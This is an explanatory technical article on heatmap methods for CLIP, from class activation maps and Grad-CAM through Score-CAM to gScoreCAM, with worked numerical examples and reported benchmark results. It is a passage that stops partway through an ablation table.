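# gScoreCAM and other class activation map methods for finding which objects CLIP relies on

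## What is a class activation map, and what does CLIP compute?

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap over an image that marks the regions that contribute to one output of a neural network. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique for image classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes such as "hen" or "barbell". CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches any piece of text, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of classes. *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed a CAM method for this kind of model. The method takes an image and a text prompt and returns a heatmap of the regions that contribute to the match between them.

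### Channels and the original map

Convolutional networks process a picture in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with one number for each position. A high number means that the filter's pattern is present around that position. The pattern may be an edge or a colour in early layers and something closer to fur or a wheel in late layers.

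Late layers have many channels and coarse grids. RN50x16, the convolutional version of CLIP on which Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests, ends in 3,072 channels of 12 × 12 cells. Sliding a filter preserves the layout of the image, so the top left cell of the grid responds mainly to the top left of the image, and stretching the grid to the size of the image matches each cell to a patch. This match is only rough, because a cell's value depends on its receptive field, the whole area of the image that can affect it. In a deep network, that area is much larger than one patch and overlaps with the receptive fields of neighbouring cells.

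Zhou and colleagues worked with networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its average over all cells. A linear classifier then multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant bias term, the score of class $c$ is

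$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\right)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\right).$$

The second expression only changes the order of the two sums, so its bracket has one value for each cell. Those values are the class activation map, and the class score is their average.

For example, a 2 × 2 grid might have two channels. The "fur" channel is 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and the "grass" channel is 2 in both bottom cells and 0 in the top ones. Each channel averages to 1. If the class "dog" has weight 1 for fur and −0.5 for grass, its score is 0.5. Its map is 4 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −1 in each bottom cell, which also averages to 0.5.

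The method was attractive because it could find objects without being trained on their outlines. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around the strongest region of each map and reached a top-5 localization error of 37.1% on the ImageNet test set, against 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with annotated boxes. However, the method only worked with certain architectures. Most networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, which Zhou and colleagues had to replace before retraining. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

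### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by reading the channel weights off the network's gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these rates over all cells of a channel and uses the average as the channel's weight:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k_{ij}\right).$$

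Here $y^c$ is the score of class $c$ before it is converted to a probability, and the layer that supplies the channels is called the target layer. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. In their test, removing the ReLU raised top-1 localization error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. In the fur-and-grass example, the ReLU would set the two bottom cells to zero.

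On the architecture that Zhou and colleagues used, the Grad-CAM map is the original CAM divided by a constant $Z$, apart from the ReLU. That architecture uses average pooling and a linear classifier, so the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of channel $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$, and the averaged gradient is the same. The division by $Z$ doesn't affect the displayed map, because software rescales the map for display.

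Elsewhere in a network the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards that variation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) compares Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient. HiResCAM divides the score among the cells correctly as long as the network behaves roughly linearly, while Grad-CAM keeps more of the channels' spatial pattern but may lose that correctness. The two agree when average pooling follows the target layer, which is not the case in CLIP. Score-CAM, the method that gScoreCAM extends, computes its weights without gradients, using the network's scores for masked copies of the image.

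In Grad-CAM's formula, $y^c$ can be any output with a gradient, not just the score of a class, which is why the method can be applied to CLIP.

### From a picture and a prompt to a number

Radford and colleagues described CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The model consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder turns a text into an embedding of the same length. The length is 1,024 in the version built on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. CLIP divides each embedding by its own length as a vector, so that only the direction matters, and then multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between them:

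$$s(x,t)=\frac{I(x)\cdot T(t)}{\lVert I(x)\rVert\,\lVert T(t)\rVert},$$

where $I(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $T(t)$ that of text $t$. This cosine similarity is the CLIP score. It can run from −1 to 1.

OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the $N^2$ similarities between every image and every text. Training raises the $N$ similarities of the true pairs and lowers the rest, which is what "contrastive" means in the model's name. The captions include no boxes or outlines, so anything CLIP learns about an object's position is a by-product of this training.

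To compare several texts, CLIP uses the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Cosines by themselves lie too close together for this, so the model first multiplies them by a scale that it learned during training and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. The scaled values are called logits. With a scale of 100, the probability of prompt $c$ is

$$p_c=\frac{e^{100\,s_c}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_k}}.$$

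That is enough to build a classifier without labelled images, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a snake", and picks the prompt with the highest probability. The text embeddings serve as the classifier's weights, which the text encoder computes directly from the prompts.

The usage example in OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository shows how much the scale amplifies small differences in cosine. It compares the project's overview diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and gives probabilities of 0.9928 for "a diagram" and 0.0042 for "a dog". The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so the logit gap here is $\ln(0.9928/0.0042)$, or about 5.46. Dividing by the scale of 100 gives a cosine gap of about 0.055.

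| Prompt | Cosine relative to "a diagram" | Probability at scale 100 | Probability if the scale were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a diagram" | 0 | 99.3% | 34.6% |
| "a dog" | −0.055 | 0.42% | 32.8% |
| "a cat" | −0.058 | 0.30% | 32.6% |

A cosine lead of about 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1, produces a probability near 100%. The probabilities also don't show how high the cosines are. Scores of 0.300, 0.245 and 0.242 would produce almost exactly these percentages, and so would 0.100, 0.045 and 0.042. A probability of 99% therefore means that one prompt fits better than the others on the list, even if none of them fits well.

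### Two kinds of image encoder

OpenAI released CLIP with two families of image encoder, and the difference affects every heatmap method. ResNet CLIP uses a convolutional network whose last layer supplies channels of the kind described above, but it replaces global average pooling with attention pooling. The network averages all cells into a summary vector, weights each cell by how closely it matches that summary, and adds up the weighted cells. It does this several times in parallel, each with a different learned comparison, and projects the combined result into the embedding.

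This leaves the original CAM undefined for ResNet CLIP, as Chen and colleagues point out. The method needs one fixed weight for each channel and class. CLIP's text embeddings resemble classifier weights, but they apply to the final image embedding, which a pooling step computes from the channels. That step combines the cells differently for each picture.

Grad-CAM still works, since the CLIP score has a gradient at every cell. Baldrati, Bertini and colleagues (2023) applied it to photographs of artworks in *Exploiting CLIP-based Multi-modal Approach for Artwork Classification and Retrieval*. They used the last convolutional layer as the target layer and replaced the class output with the text embedding of the work's description, so the heatmap depends on the description's wording. They judged four examples by eye and found that the maps covered the most significant parts of the works, but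 this is a weak test of the technique.

ViT CLIP uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into square patches and represents each by a vector, or token. The ViT-B/32 version uses a 7 × 7 grid of patches, which gives 49 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, and adds one class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. In every layer, the tokens exchange information through attention. After the last layer, CLIP computes the image embedding from the class token alone.

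A transformer has no convolutional channels, but one can arrange the 49 patch tokens in their original 7 × 7 grid and treat each of a token's 768 numbers as a channel. Chen and colleagues do this at the second-to-last layer, because the patch tokens in the last layer no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero. Each cell is less closely tied to a place in the image than in a ResNet, because attention can carry information between any two patches from the first layer on.

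### The score for one prompt, or its lead over others

Every CLIP heatmap explains either the raw similarity between the picture and a single prompt, or the probability of that prompt after a softmax over a list of prompts. These two scores can give different heatmaps for the same picture.

For Grad-CAM the relation between them is exact. Write $E_c$ for the map that Grad-CAM computes from the logit of prompt $c$, before the ReLU. A probability rises when its own logit rises and falls when any other logit rises, so its gradient mixes the gradients of all the logits. Cai works this through and obtains the map for the probability:

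$$E^{\text{softmax}}_c=p_c\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k).$$

The softmax map is thus the prompt's map minus the other prompts' maps, each weighted by that prompt's probability. Cai derived the formula for classifiers with a fixed set of classes, but the algebra holds for any list of logits, including CLIP's.

Suppose the diagram has two notable regions, the lettering and the boxes and arrows. The lettering has the value 3 in the raw maps of all three prompts, perhaps because text in a picture raises its similarity to almost any phrase. The boxes and arrows have the value 2 for "a diagram" and 0 for "a dog" and "a cat". The raw map for "a diagram" is then strongest on the lettering, but in the softmax map the lettering cancels out and only the boxes and arrows remain. Both maps are correct, because the lettering contributes most to the similarity but nothing to the lead over the other two prompts.

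The softmax map also changes with the list, even when the picture, the prompt and the raw similarity stay the same. For "a dog", nearly all of the subtraction comes from "a diagram", which has 99.3% of the probability, so features that dogs share with cats stay in the map. If "a diagram" is removed from the list, the softmax gives "a dog" 58% and "a cat" 42%. The map for "a dog" is then proportional to the dog map minus the cat map, so features common to both cancel.

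The softmax version works better when a picture contains several objects. In Cai's example, a photograph shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The raw Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" also covers the boxer, but the softmax map does not. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, measured the effect on CLIP. They used Grad-CAM to outline objects in PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, and compared the outlines with human annotations by intersection over union (the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together). Raw logits gave an average of 49.4%. A softmax over the 20 class names raised it to 53.3%, and adding prompts for common backgrounds raised it to 58.6%. The gain was largest for objects that usually appear in the same setting. The score for "boat", which the raw maps confused with water, rose by 22.8 percentage points, and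 the score for "train", which they confused with railway, rose by 13.7.

More than half of the overall gain came from adding background prompts, so the benefit depends on someone guessing the right competing prompts. The numbers also measure how closely the maps match human-drawn outlines. If water does raise the CLIP score for "boat", a raw map that marks the water correctly explains that score, even though it falls outside the boat's outline. With the softmax, the map instead explains the score for "boat" relative to the other prompts, which makes it look more like a boat.

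*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives another argument against raw scores. It describes a classifier altered so that one corner of its last grid adds the same amount to every logit. The equal additions cancel in the softmax, so the probabilities and the softmax Grad-CAM maps do not change, but the raw maps become badly distorted. This is a defect when the map is meant to explain a classification. It matters less for CLIP, because many applications use the similarity itself, for instance to rank pictures by how well they match a search phrase. An amount added equally to every prompt's score can still differ between pictures and so affect their ranking.

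Softmax maps can also fail when $p_c$ is close to 1, because every competitor's probability is then close to 0 and the whole expression shrinks towards zero. In Cai's example, a classifier recognises an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, and the raw map finds the animal but the softmax map does not. For this reason, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours softmax scores in general but allows that Grad-CAM may do better without them. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM methods performed better on probabilities. The problem is probably smaller for CLIP than for the axolotl classifier, because that degree of certainty against a single competitor would require a lead of about 0.35 in cosine, six times the lead of "a diagram" over "a dog". Cai's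 remedy is to explain the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability, so that the raw map still contributes when the softmax part shrinks.

gScoreCAM works with a single prompt and no competitors. It scores masked copies of the picture by their similarity to that prompt, so its heatmaps concern the raw CLIP score, including whatever "dog" shares with every other text.

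## How does Score-CAM decide which channels matter?

Score-CAM uses each channel as a mask, so that the picture stays visible only where the channel is active. It then runs the network on the masked picture, and the resulting score determines the channel's weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) developed Score-CAM for image classifiers because they doubted that gradients are a good measure of importance.

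### The case against gradients

One problem with gradients, according to the Score-CAM paper, is saturation. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and networks contain functions that are flat for some inputs. The sigmoid function, which squeezes any number to between 0 and 1, is nearly flat for large inputs, and ReLU is completely flat for negative ones. A feature can therefore be the main reason for a high score and still have a gradient near zero, because slightly more or less of it would barely change the score.

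Wang and colleagues also describe a problem called false confidence, where a channel with a higher Grad-CAM weight raises the score less than a channel with a lower weight. They picked channels at random, kept only the part of the picture that each one highlights, and recorded how far the score rose above that of a blank baseline. In their example, three channels had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and the one with the highest weight, which covered the head, raised the score the least.

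This example is limited because it uses only three channels from one picture, and a Grad-CAM map depends on the channels' values as well as their weights. A channel with a weight of 0.021 and large values can add more to the map than one with a weight of 0.035 and small values.

Wang and colleagues suspected that vanishing gradients and the averaging of gradients over all cells might both contribute to the problem. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to blame the averaging. They prove that averaged gradients never give a better worst-case estimate of how the score responds to small changes than a weighting that takes its spatial pattern from the gradients themselves. The two are equally good only if the dominant spatial pattern in the gradients is flat. Their method therefore keeps the gradients and lets the weight vary from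 cell to cell, whereas Score-CAM drops the gradients and keeps a single weight for each channel.

### The algorithm

For a picture $X$, a class $c$ and a target layer with channels $A^k$, Score-CAM works as follows:

1. Run the network on $X$ and record every channel $A^k$. Wang and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer, but any convolutional layer will do.
2. Stretch each channel to the size of the picture. Call the result $U^k$.
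3. Rescale its values to the range from 0 to 1:
$$H^k=\frac{U^k-\min U^k}{\max U^k-\min U^k}.$$
4. Multiply the picture by this mask, pixel by pixel, to get $X\circ H^k$. A mask value of 1 leaves a pixel unchanged, 0 blanks it out, and values in between weaken it.
5. Run the network on the masked picture and read off the score of class $c$.
6. Subtract the score of a baseline picture $X_b$. Wang and colleagues use an input of all zeros:
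$$S_k=f^c(X\circ H^k)-f^c(X_b).$$
7. Apply a softmax over the channels:
$$\alpha_k=\frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$
8. Add up the original channels with these weights and set negative values to zero:
$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\right).$$

In the fur-and-grass example from the previous section, the fur channel is 4 at the top left, the grass channel is 2 in both bottom cells, and their weights for "dog" are 1 and −0.5. Assume that blanking out part of the picture sets the channels there to zero. The fur mask leaves only the top left visible, which gives a dog score of 1. The grass mask leaves only the bottom half visible, which gives −0.5. A blank picture scores 0, so subtracting its score leaves 1 and −0.5, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.82 and 0.18. The final map is 3.27 at the top left and 0.36 in each bottom cell.

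### What the softmax does to the weights

Subtracting the baseline has no effect on this map. The baseline score $b=f^c(X_b)$ is the same for every channel, so it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_k-b}}{\sum_j e^{f_j-b}}=\frac{e^{-b}e^{f_k}}{e^{-b}\sum_j e^{f_j}}=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

where $f_k$ is the score of the picture masked by channel $k$. *Poly-CAM* (2022) lists black, grey and blurred pictures as baselines in earlier work, and *Cluster-CAM* (2023) allows the original picture itself. With the softmax, all of these give the same heatmap.

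The choice of baseline does matter without the softmax. Score-CAM exists both with and without the softmax, so two heatmaps labelled "Score-CAM" can come from different formulas. Wang and colleagues' formal definition uses the raw differences $S_k$ as weights, while their algorithm uses the softmax. *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) follows the definition, with a black image as the baseline. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses the class probability of the masked input directly, with no baseline.

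In the fur-and-grass example, the raw differences of 1 and −0.5 equal the weights of the original CAM, and they give the bottom cells a value of −1. The softmax makes every weight positive, so the grass now counts slightly in favour of "dog", although it lowers the dog score. Channels that come from a ReLU have no negative values either, so their weighted sum can't be negative. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) points out that this leaves the final ReLU with nothing to remove. A Score-CAM map of this kind can't show evidence against a class, so a region that counts against "dog" looks much the same as one that has no effect.

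Wang and colleagues chose the softmax because scores vary in size between runs, and they considered relative values more meaningful than absolute ones. Their evidence is a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. With raw logits as weights, the map for the dog was correct, but the map for "tiger cat" covered both animals. With the softmax, each map covered the right animal, even though the network gave the cat a lower probability than the dog.

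This resembles the effect of a softmax over competing classes, but the algorithm's softmax runs over channels, and the dog's score doesn't enter the map for "tiger cat". The improvement probably comes from the exponential function, which enlarges differences between channels. Suppose a channel over the cat gives "tiger cat" a score of 10 and a channel over the dog gives it 8. As raw weights, these differ by a factor of 1.25, so the dog stays clearly visible. After the softmax, they differ by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the dog fades.

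How much the softmax helps therefore depends on the scale of the scores. If probabilities replace the logits, the scores differ by at most 1, so the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest. CLIP's cosine similarities lie even closer together. A gap of 0.05 between two of them would make one weight only 5% larger than the other, but multiplying the scores by CLIP's scale of 100 would make it about 148 times larger. When the weights are nearly equal, the map is close to an unweighted average of all the channels, which is the same for every class or prompt.

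### The score belongs to the pixels

Score-CAM's weights measure how the pixels a channel covers affect the class score. The network processes the masked picture with all its channels, so the weight doesn't isolate the contribution of the channel that supplied the mask. Suppose a channel responds to collars and is active on a dog's neck and lower face. Its mask leaves part of the face visible, the network recognises the dog from that, and the collar channel gets a high weight for "dog" even if later layers don't use that channel. Two channels whose activation maps have the same shape get the same weight, even if the network uses them differently.

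The test also measures only how high the score is when the network sees a region alone. *Poly-CAM* adds the reverse test, which hides only that region and measures how far the score falls. The two tests can disagree. If a picture shows two dogs, either dog alone may be enough for a high score, but hiding one may barely lower it.

Ablation-CAM, an earlier method, comes closer to measuring the channel's own effect. As *Cluster-CAM* explains, it sets one channel to zero inside the network, without changing the picture, and records the change in the score. However, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *FD-CAM* that many channels in a layer are nearly alike, so when one is removed, the others can still supply the same information and the score may hardly change.

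Even a well-measured weight can mislead, because it applies to the whole channel. To show this, Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut the connections between a network's classifier and the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last grid, so that the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows had no influence on the output. The network still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0% on ImageNet, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the cut. They then made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture had two animals of the same class, one in the part that could affect the output and one mostly in the bottom strip that couldn't.

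Score-CAM still marked the blind strip. The size of the map there, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values, averaged 19.9% of the size of the whole map on one set and 18.5% on the other. Grad-CAM's figures were slightly higher, at 22.7% and 21.6%. A channel that responds to fur is active on both animals, so it can get a high weight because of the visible animal and then highlight the hidden one too. HiResCAM, which weights each cell separately, scored 0% on both sets, but its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the picture, including areas the network could partly see.

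### Random masks and combined weights

Score-CAM builds on an older method that doesn't use channels at all. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, masked pictures at random, which requires no access to the inside of the network. RISE fills a 7 × 7 grid with zeros and ones with equal probability, stretches it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the picture and crops it at a random offset. Smooth masks avoid sharp edges, which can themselves change a network's output. After $N$ such masks $M_i$, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

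$$R(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(X\circ M_i)\,M_i(\lambda),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. Apart from the smoothing, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, this is the average score of the masked pictures in which the pixel is visible.

For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues needed 4,000 masks for VGG16, a widely used classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and chance variation still left some maps noisy. Score-CAM needs no random sampling because its masks follow shapes that the network has already picked out in the picture. But its masks show some pixels more often than others, whereas RISE shows every pixel about equally often. If forty channels are active on a dog's face and two on its tail, the face gets a higher value even when all the masked pictures have the same score and the channels are equally strong.

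FD-CAM is designed to correct two other weaknesses, the near-duplicate channels and the poor separation of classes with low scores. Li and colleagues give the example of a picture that a network classifies as "dog" with 97.12% probability and "cat" with 0.68%. Masking may change such a small score very little, so the resulting weights are a poor guide to where the cat is, but gradients can still be large for an improbable class.

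For each channel, FD-CAM finds the 5% of channels whose grids are most similar to it. It switches this group off and records the drop in the score, then switches on only this group and records the score that remains. The average of the two numbers is the channel's score $s_k$. FD-CAM then rescales $s_k$ and the Grad-CAM weight $\alpha_k$ to the range from 0 to 1 across the channels and combines them:

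$$w_k=\hat\alpha_k\,e^{\hat s_k}-0.5.$$

Subtracting 0.5 allows some weights to be negative, which Score-CAM's softmax rules out. Li and colleagues tested the subtraction by removing and restoring pixels in the map's order of importance and tracking the class probability. The combined score was 0.453 with the subtraction and 0.439 without it (higher is better), so negative weights appear to help a little. The complete method also separated classes better than Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the brightest point of its map fell inside a box around the named object in 83.7% of cases, compared with 81.2% for Grad-CAM and 78.5% for Score-CAM. This is stronger evidence on class separation than Wang and colleagues' single photograph of a dog and a cat.

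All these methods score channels or masks separately. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) instead adjusts all the channel weights together for each picture, to maximize the class score of the picture masked by the combined map.

### The cost of one run per channel

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass to compute the network's output and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Score-CAM needs one forward pass to produce the channels and then another for each channel. Software can process the masked pictures in batches, but the computation still grows with the number of channels.

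Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021), in *Group-CAM*, reduced the number of runs by merging channels before masking. Group-CAM multiplies each channel by its Grad-CAM weight, divides the channels into 32 groups of neighbours and adds up each group. It then sets negative values and everything below the group's 70th percentile to zero, and rescales the result into a mask. The hidden part of the picture shows a blurred copy instead of a blank area:

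$$X_g=X\circ M_g+\tilde X\circ(1-M_g),$$

where $M_g$ is the mask of group $g$ and $\tilde X$ is the blurred picture. The weight of each mask is the score of $X_g$ minus the score of $\tilde X$, with no softmax. The baseline therefore affects the map here, both through the subtraction and through what the network sees in the hidden areas.

Few groups are enough. In a test like Li and colleagues', where one removes and restores pixels, Group-CAM's combined result rose from 50.5 with one group to 54.2 with 32. Another eightfold increase, to 256 groups, added only 0.4. The authors also timed several methods on one graphics card:

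| Method | Masks | Forward passes on masked pictures | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | None | None | 0.03 |
| Group-CAM | 32 groups of gradient-weighted channels | 32 | 0.09 |
| Score-CAM | Every channel | One per channel | 2.46 |
| RISE | Random grids | Thousands | 38.23 |

Score-CAM took 82 times as long as Grad-CAM in this comparison, but the gap varies with the network, hardware and software. On a smaller graphics card and a different network, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured 7.5 seconds for Score-CAM and 0.9 seconds for Grad-CAM, a factor of about eight.

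For CLIP's RN50x16, Score-CAM would have to run the image encoder on 3,072 masked copies of each image, one for each channel in the last layer. The masks don't depend on the text, so the resulting embeddings could be reused for any prompt. Group-CAM can't do this because its masks depend on gradients, which change with the class or prompt.

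## How does gScoreCAM adapt score weighting to CLIP?

gScoreCAM applies Score-CAM to about a tenth of the channels. It uses gradients to pick the channels that look most relevant to the prompt, and then weights those channels by the CLIP scores of the masked images. Chen and colleagues designed it to fix two problems that Score-CAM has with CLIP.

One problem with score weighting is that it needs 3,072 masked copies of the image to make a single heatmap on RN50x16. The larger RN50x64 needs 4,096, one for each channel in its last layer.

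The other problem is that CLIP's channels respond to many things at once, including written text. Chen and colleagues describe the channels of CLIP's ResNet-50 as very noisy compared with those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Score-CAM's softmax gives every channel a positive weight, so the map also includes the other things each channel responds to. In one photograph, the Score-CAM map for a tennis racket also covered the court. Chen and colleagues convert each map into a box by drawing a rectangle around its largest connected region. The box from this map missed the racket entirely, but when the map used only 300 channels, the box overlapped the racket with an IoU of 0.649.

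### The algorithm

The target layer in RN50x16 is the last convolutional layer, which has 3,072 channels of 12 × 12 cells. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $t$, gScoreCAM works as follows:

1. Run CLIP once on the picture and the prompt, and record every channel $A^i$.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of the CLIP score $s$ at every cell.
3. Average the gradients over the 144 cells of each channel:
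$$g_i=\frac{1}{144}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^i_{uv}}.$$
Keep the $k$ channels with the highest averages and turn them into masks, as in Score-CAM. Chen and colleagues use $k=300$.
4. Run CLIP on each of the 300 masked pictures and record the score $s_i$ for the prompt.
5. Apply a softmax to these scores and add up the selected channels, where $T$ is the set of channels kept in step 3:
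$$M=\sum_{i\in T}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in T}e^{s_j}}\,A^i.$$

This takes 301 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 3,073 forward passes for Score-CAM. If $k$ equals the total number of channels, the result is the Score-CAM map. An online version of gScoreCAM on Replicate lets users set $k$ from 1 to 3,072.

Grad-CAM uses the average gradient $g_i$ as a channel's weight. gScoreCAM uses it only to choose channels, so the channel that ranks 300th can still get the largest weight if its masked picture has the highest score. The ranking also ignores how active a channel is, so a channel with a high average gradient may be one of the 300 chosen even if it is almost blank for a particular picture and adds little to the map.

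Chen and colleagues describe the averaging in two conflicting ways. In their description of the method, they average the gradients "over three color channels". In their ablation study, which changes one part of the method at a time, they average over the width and height of the grid. Only the second fits the algorithm, because the gradients come from a layer with 3,072 channels, and colour channels exist only in the input picture. In *DecomCAM*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) select channels in the same way and write the criterion as a sum over the grid, which gives the same ranking as an average because all channels in a layer have the same number of cells.

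### How the scale of the score affects the weights

For example, a layer might have four channels whose average gradients for "dog" are 0.8, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.6. With $k=2$, gScoreCAM keeps the first two. Suppose the first is active only on the dog's head and the second only on the lawn, and the masked pictures have cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 with "dog". The softmax can use either these cosines or CLIP's logits, which are the cosines multiplied by about 100.

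| Channel | Average gradient | Cosine of masked picture | Weight from raw cosines | Weight at scale 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.99995 |
| Lawn | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.475 | 0.00005 |
| Third | −0.1 | Not computed | Dropped | Dropped |
| Fourth | −0.6 | Not computed | Dropped | Dropped |

If both channels have the value 4 where they are active, the raw cosines give a map of 2.10 on the head and 1.90 on the lawn, so the lawn is almost as bright as the head. Scaling the cosines by 100 gives 4.00 on the head and 0.0002 on the lawn, which makes the lawn invisible.

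Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP to rate image captions. They observed no negative cosines, and the values were generally between about 0 and 0.4. If the softmax uses raw cosines in this range, the largest weight is at most $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, times the smallest. gScoreCAM's map would then be close to a plain average of the 300 channels it selects, so the prompt would affect the map almost entirely through the gradients.

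At a scale of 100, the scores matter much more. If one channel scores 0.30 and the other 299 all score 0.25, that channel gets 33% of the total weight. The scale therefore determines whether gScoreCAM relies mainly on gradients or mainly on scores.

### Which scale did Chen and colleagues use?

The equations in the gScoreCAM paper apply a softmax to the CLIP score but don't specify the score's scale. Chen and colleagues built their methods on PyTorchCAM, an open-source library for heatmaps. The library's implementation of Wang and colleagues' Score-CAM applies the softmax directly to the number the model returns, without scaling it or subtracting a baseline.

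*Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the library's PyPI page, lists similarity between embeddings among the outputs the library can explain. The scale therefore depends on whether the code that connects CLIP to the library returns CLIP's logits, which include the factor of 100, or computes the cosine from the two embeddings, which leaves it out.

Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence with an experiment testing whether each method gives high weights to channels that coincide with the object. For every channel, they thresholded the activation map at 20 values between 0 and 0.95, measured the IoU with the annotated object at each threshold, and took the area under the curve. They then used each method's weights to average these areas across channels. The results also include Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM, variants of Grad-CAM with different formulas for the weights.

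| Source of the weights | Weighted average overlap |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0357 |
| Equal weights | 0.0380 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0390 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.0421 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0881 |
| gScoreCAM | 0.0936 |

Score-CAM's result is 2.3 times the result with equal weights, and raw cosines could hardly produce such a large difference. If the scores of the masked pictures span a range $r$, no channel's softmax weight can exceed $e^r$ times the equal weight, so the weighted average can't exceed $e^r$ times the equal-weight average. A factor of 2.3 therefore requires $r$ to be at least 0.84, which is twice the range that Hessel and colleagues observed. A range of 0.4 would give a result of at most 0.057. If the cosines are multiplied by 100, they need to differ by only 0.0084.

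This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Chen and colleagues used scaled scores. Hessel and colleagues used complete photographs and a different version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, so the range for masked pictures in RN50x16 may differ, although a range of 0.84 seems unlikely. The baseline is a larger uncertainty, because Chen and colleagues describe it both as equal weights for all channels and as a simple average of the activation maps. If 0.0380 is the overlap of one averaged map, and not the average of 3,072 separate overlaps, the calculation doesn't apply.

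gScoreCAM's own figure of 0.0936 doesn't settle the question either. It could exceed 0.0380 even with equal weights, if the 300 selected channels overlap with the object better than the rest do.

Results on COCO, a set of everyday scenes that often contain several objects, also suggest that Score-CAM's scores were scaled. With nearly equal weights, Score-CAM would draw almost the same box for every object in a scene. EigenCAM does something similar, because it shows the main pattern in the channels and ignores the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that 11.4% of EigenCAM's boxes on COCO were correct with RN50x16, whereas Chen and colleagues report 20.4% for Score-CAM. This comparison is only suggestive, because EigenCAM's map is not a plain average of the channels.

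### What the gradients and the scores contribute

To choose $k$, Chen and colleagues ran gScoreCAM with different numbers of channels and also with 300 randomly picked channels, which they still weighted by CLIP score. The figures below are percentages of correct boxes on COCO and on ImageNet-v2, a set of 10,000 photographs that mostly show one central object. A COCO box counts as correct if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5. The ImageNet-v2 figure is an average over three IoU thresholds, one below 0.5, one at 0.5 and one above it. The first and last rows come from the paper's main comparison.

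| Method and channels | ImageNet-v2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, all 3,072 | 38.90 | 11.59 |
| Score weights, random 300 | 55.12 | 18.55 |
| gScoreCAM, top 20 | 49.83 | 15.72 |
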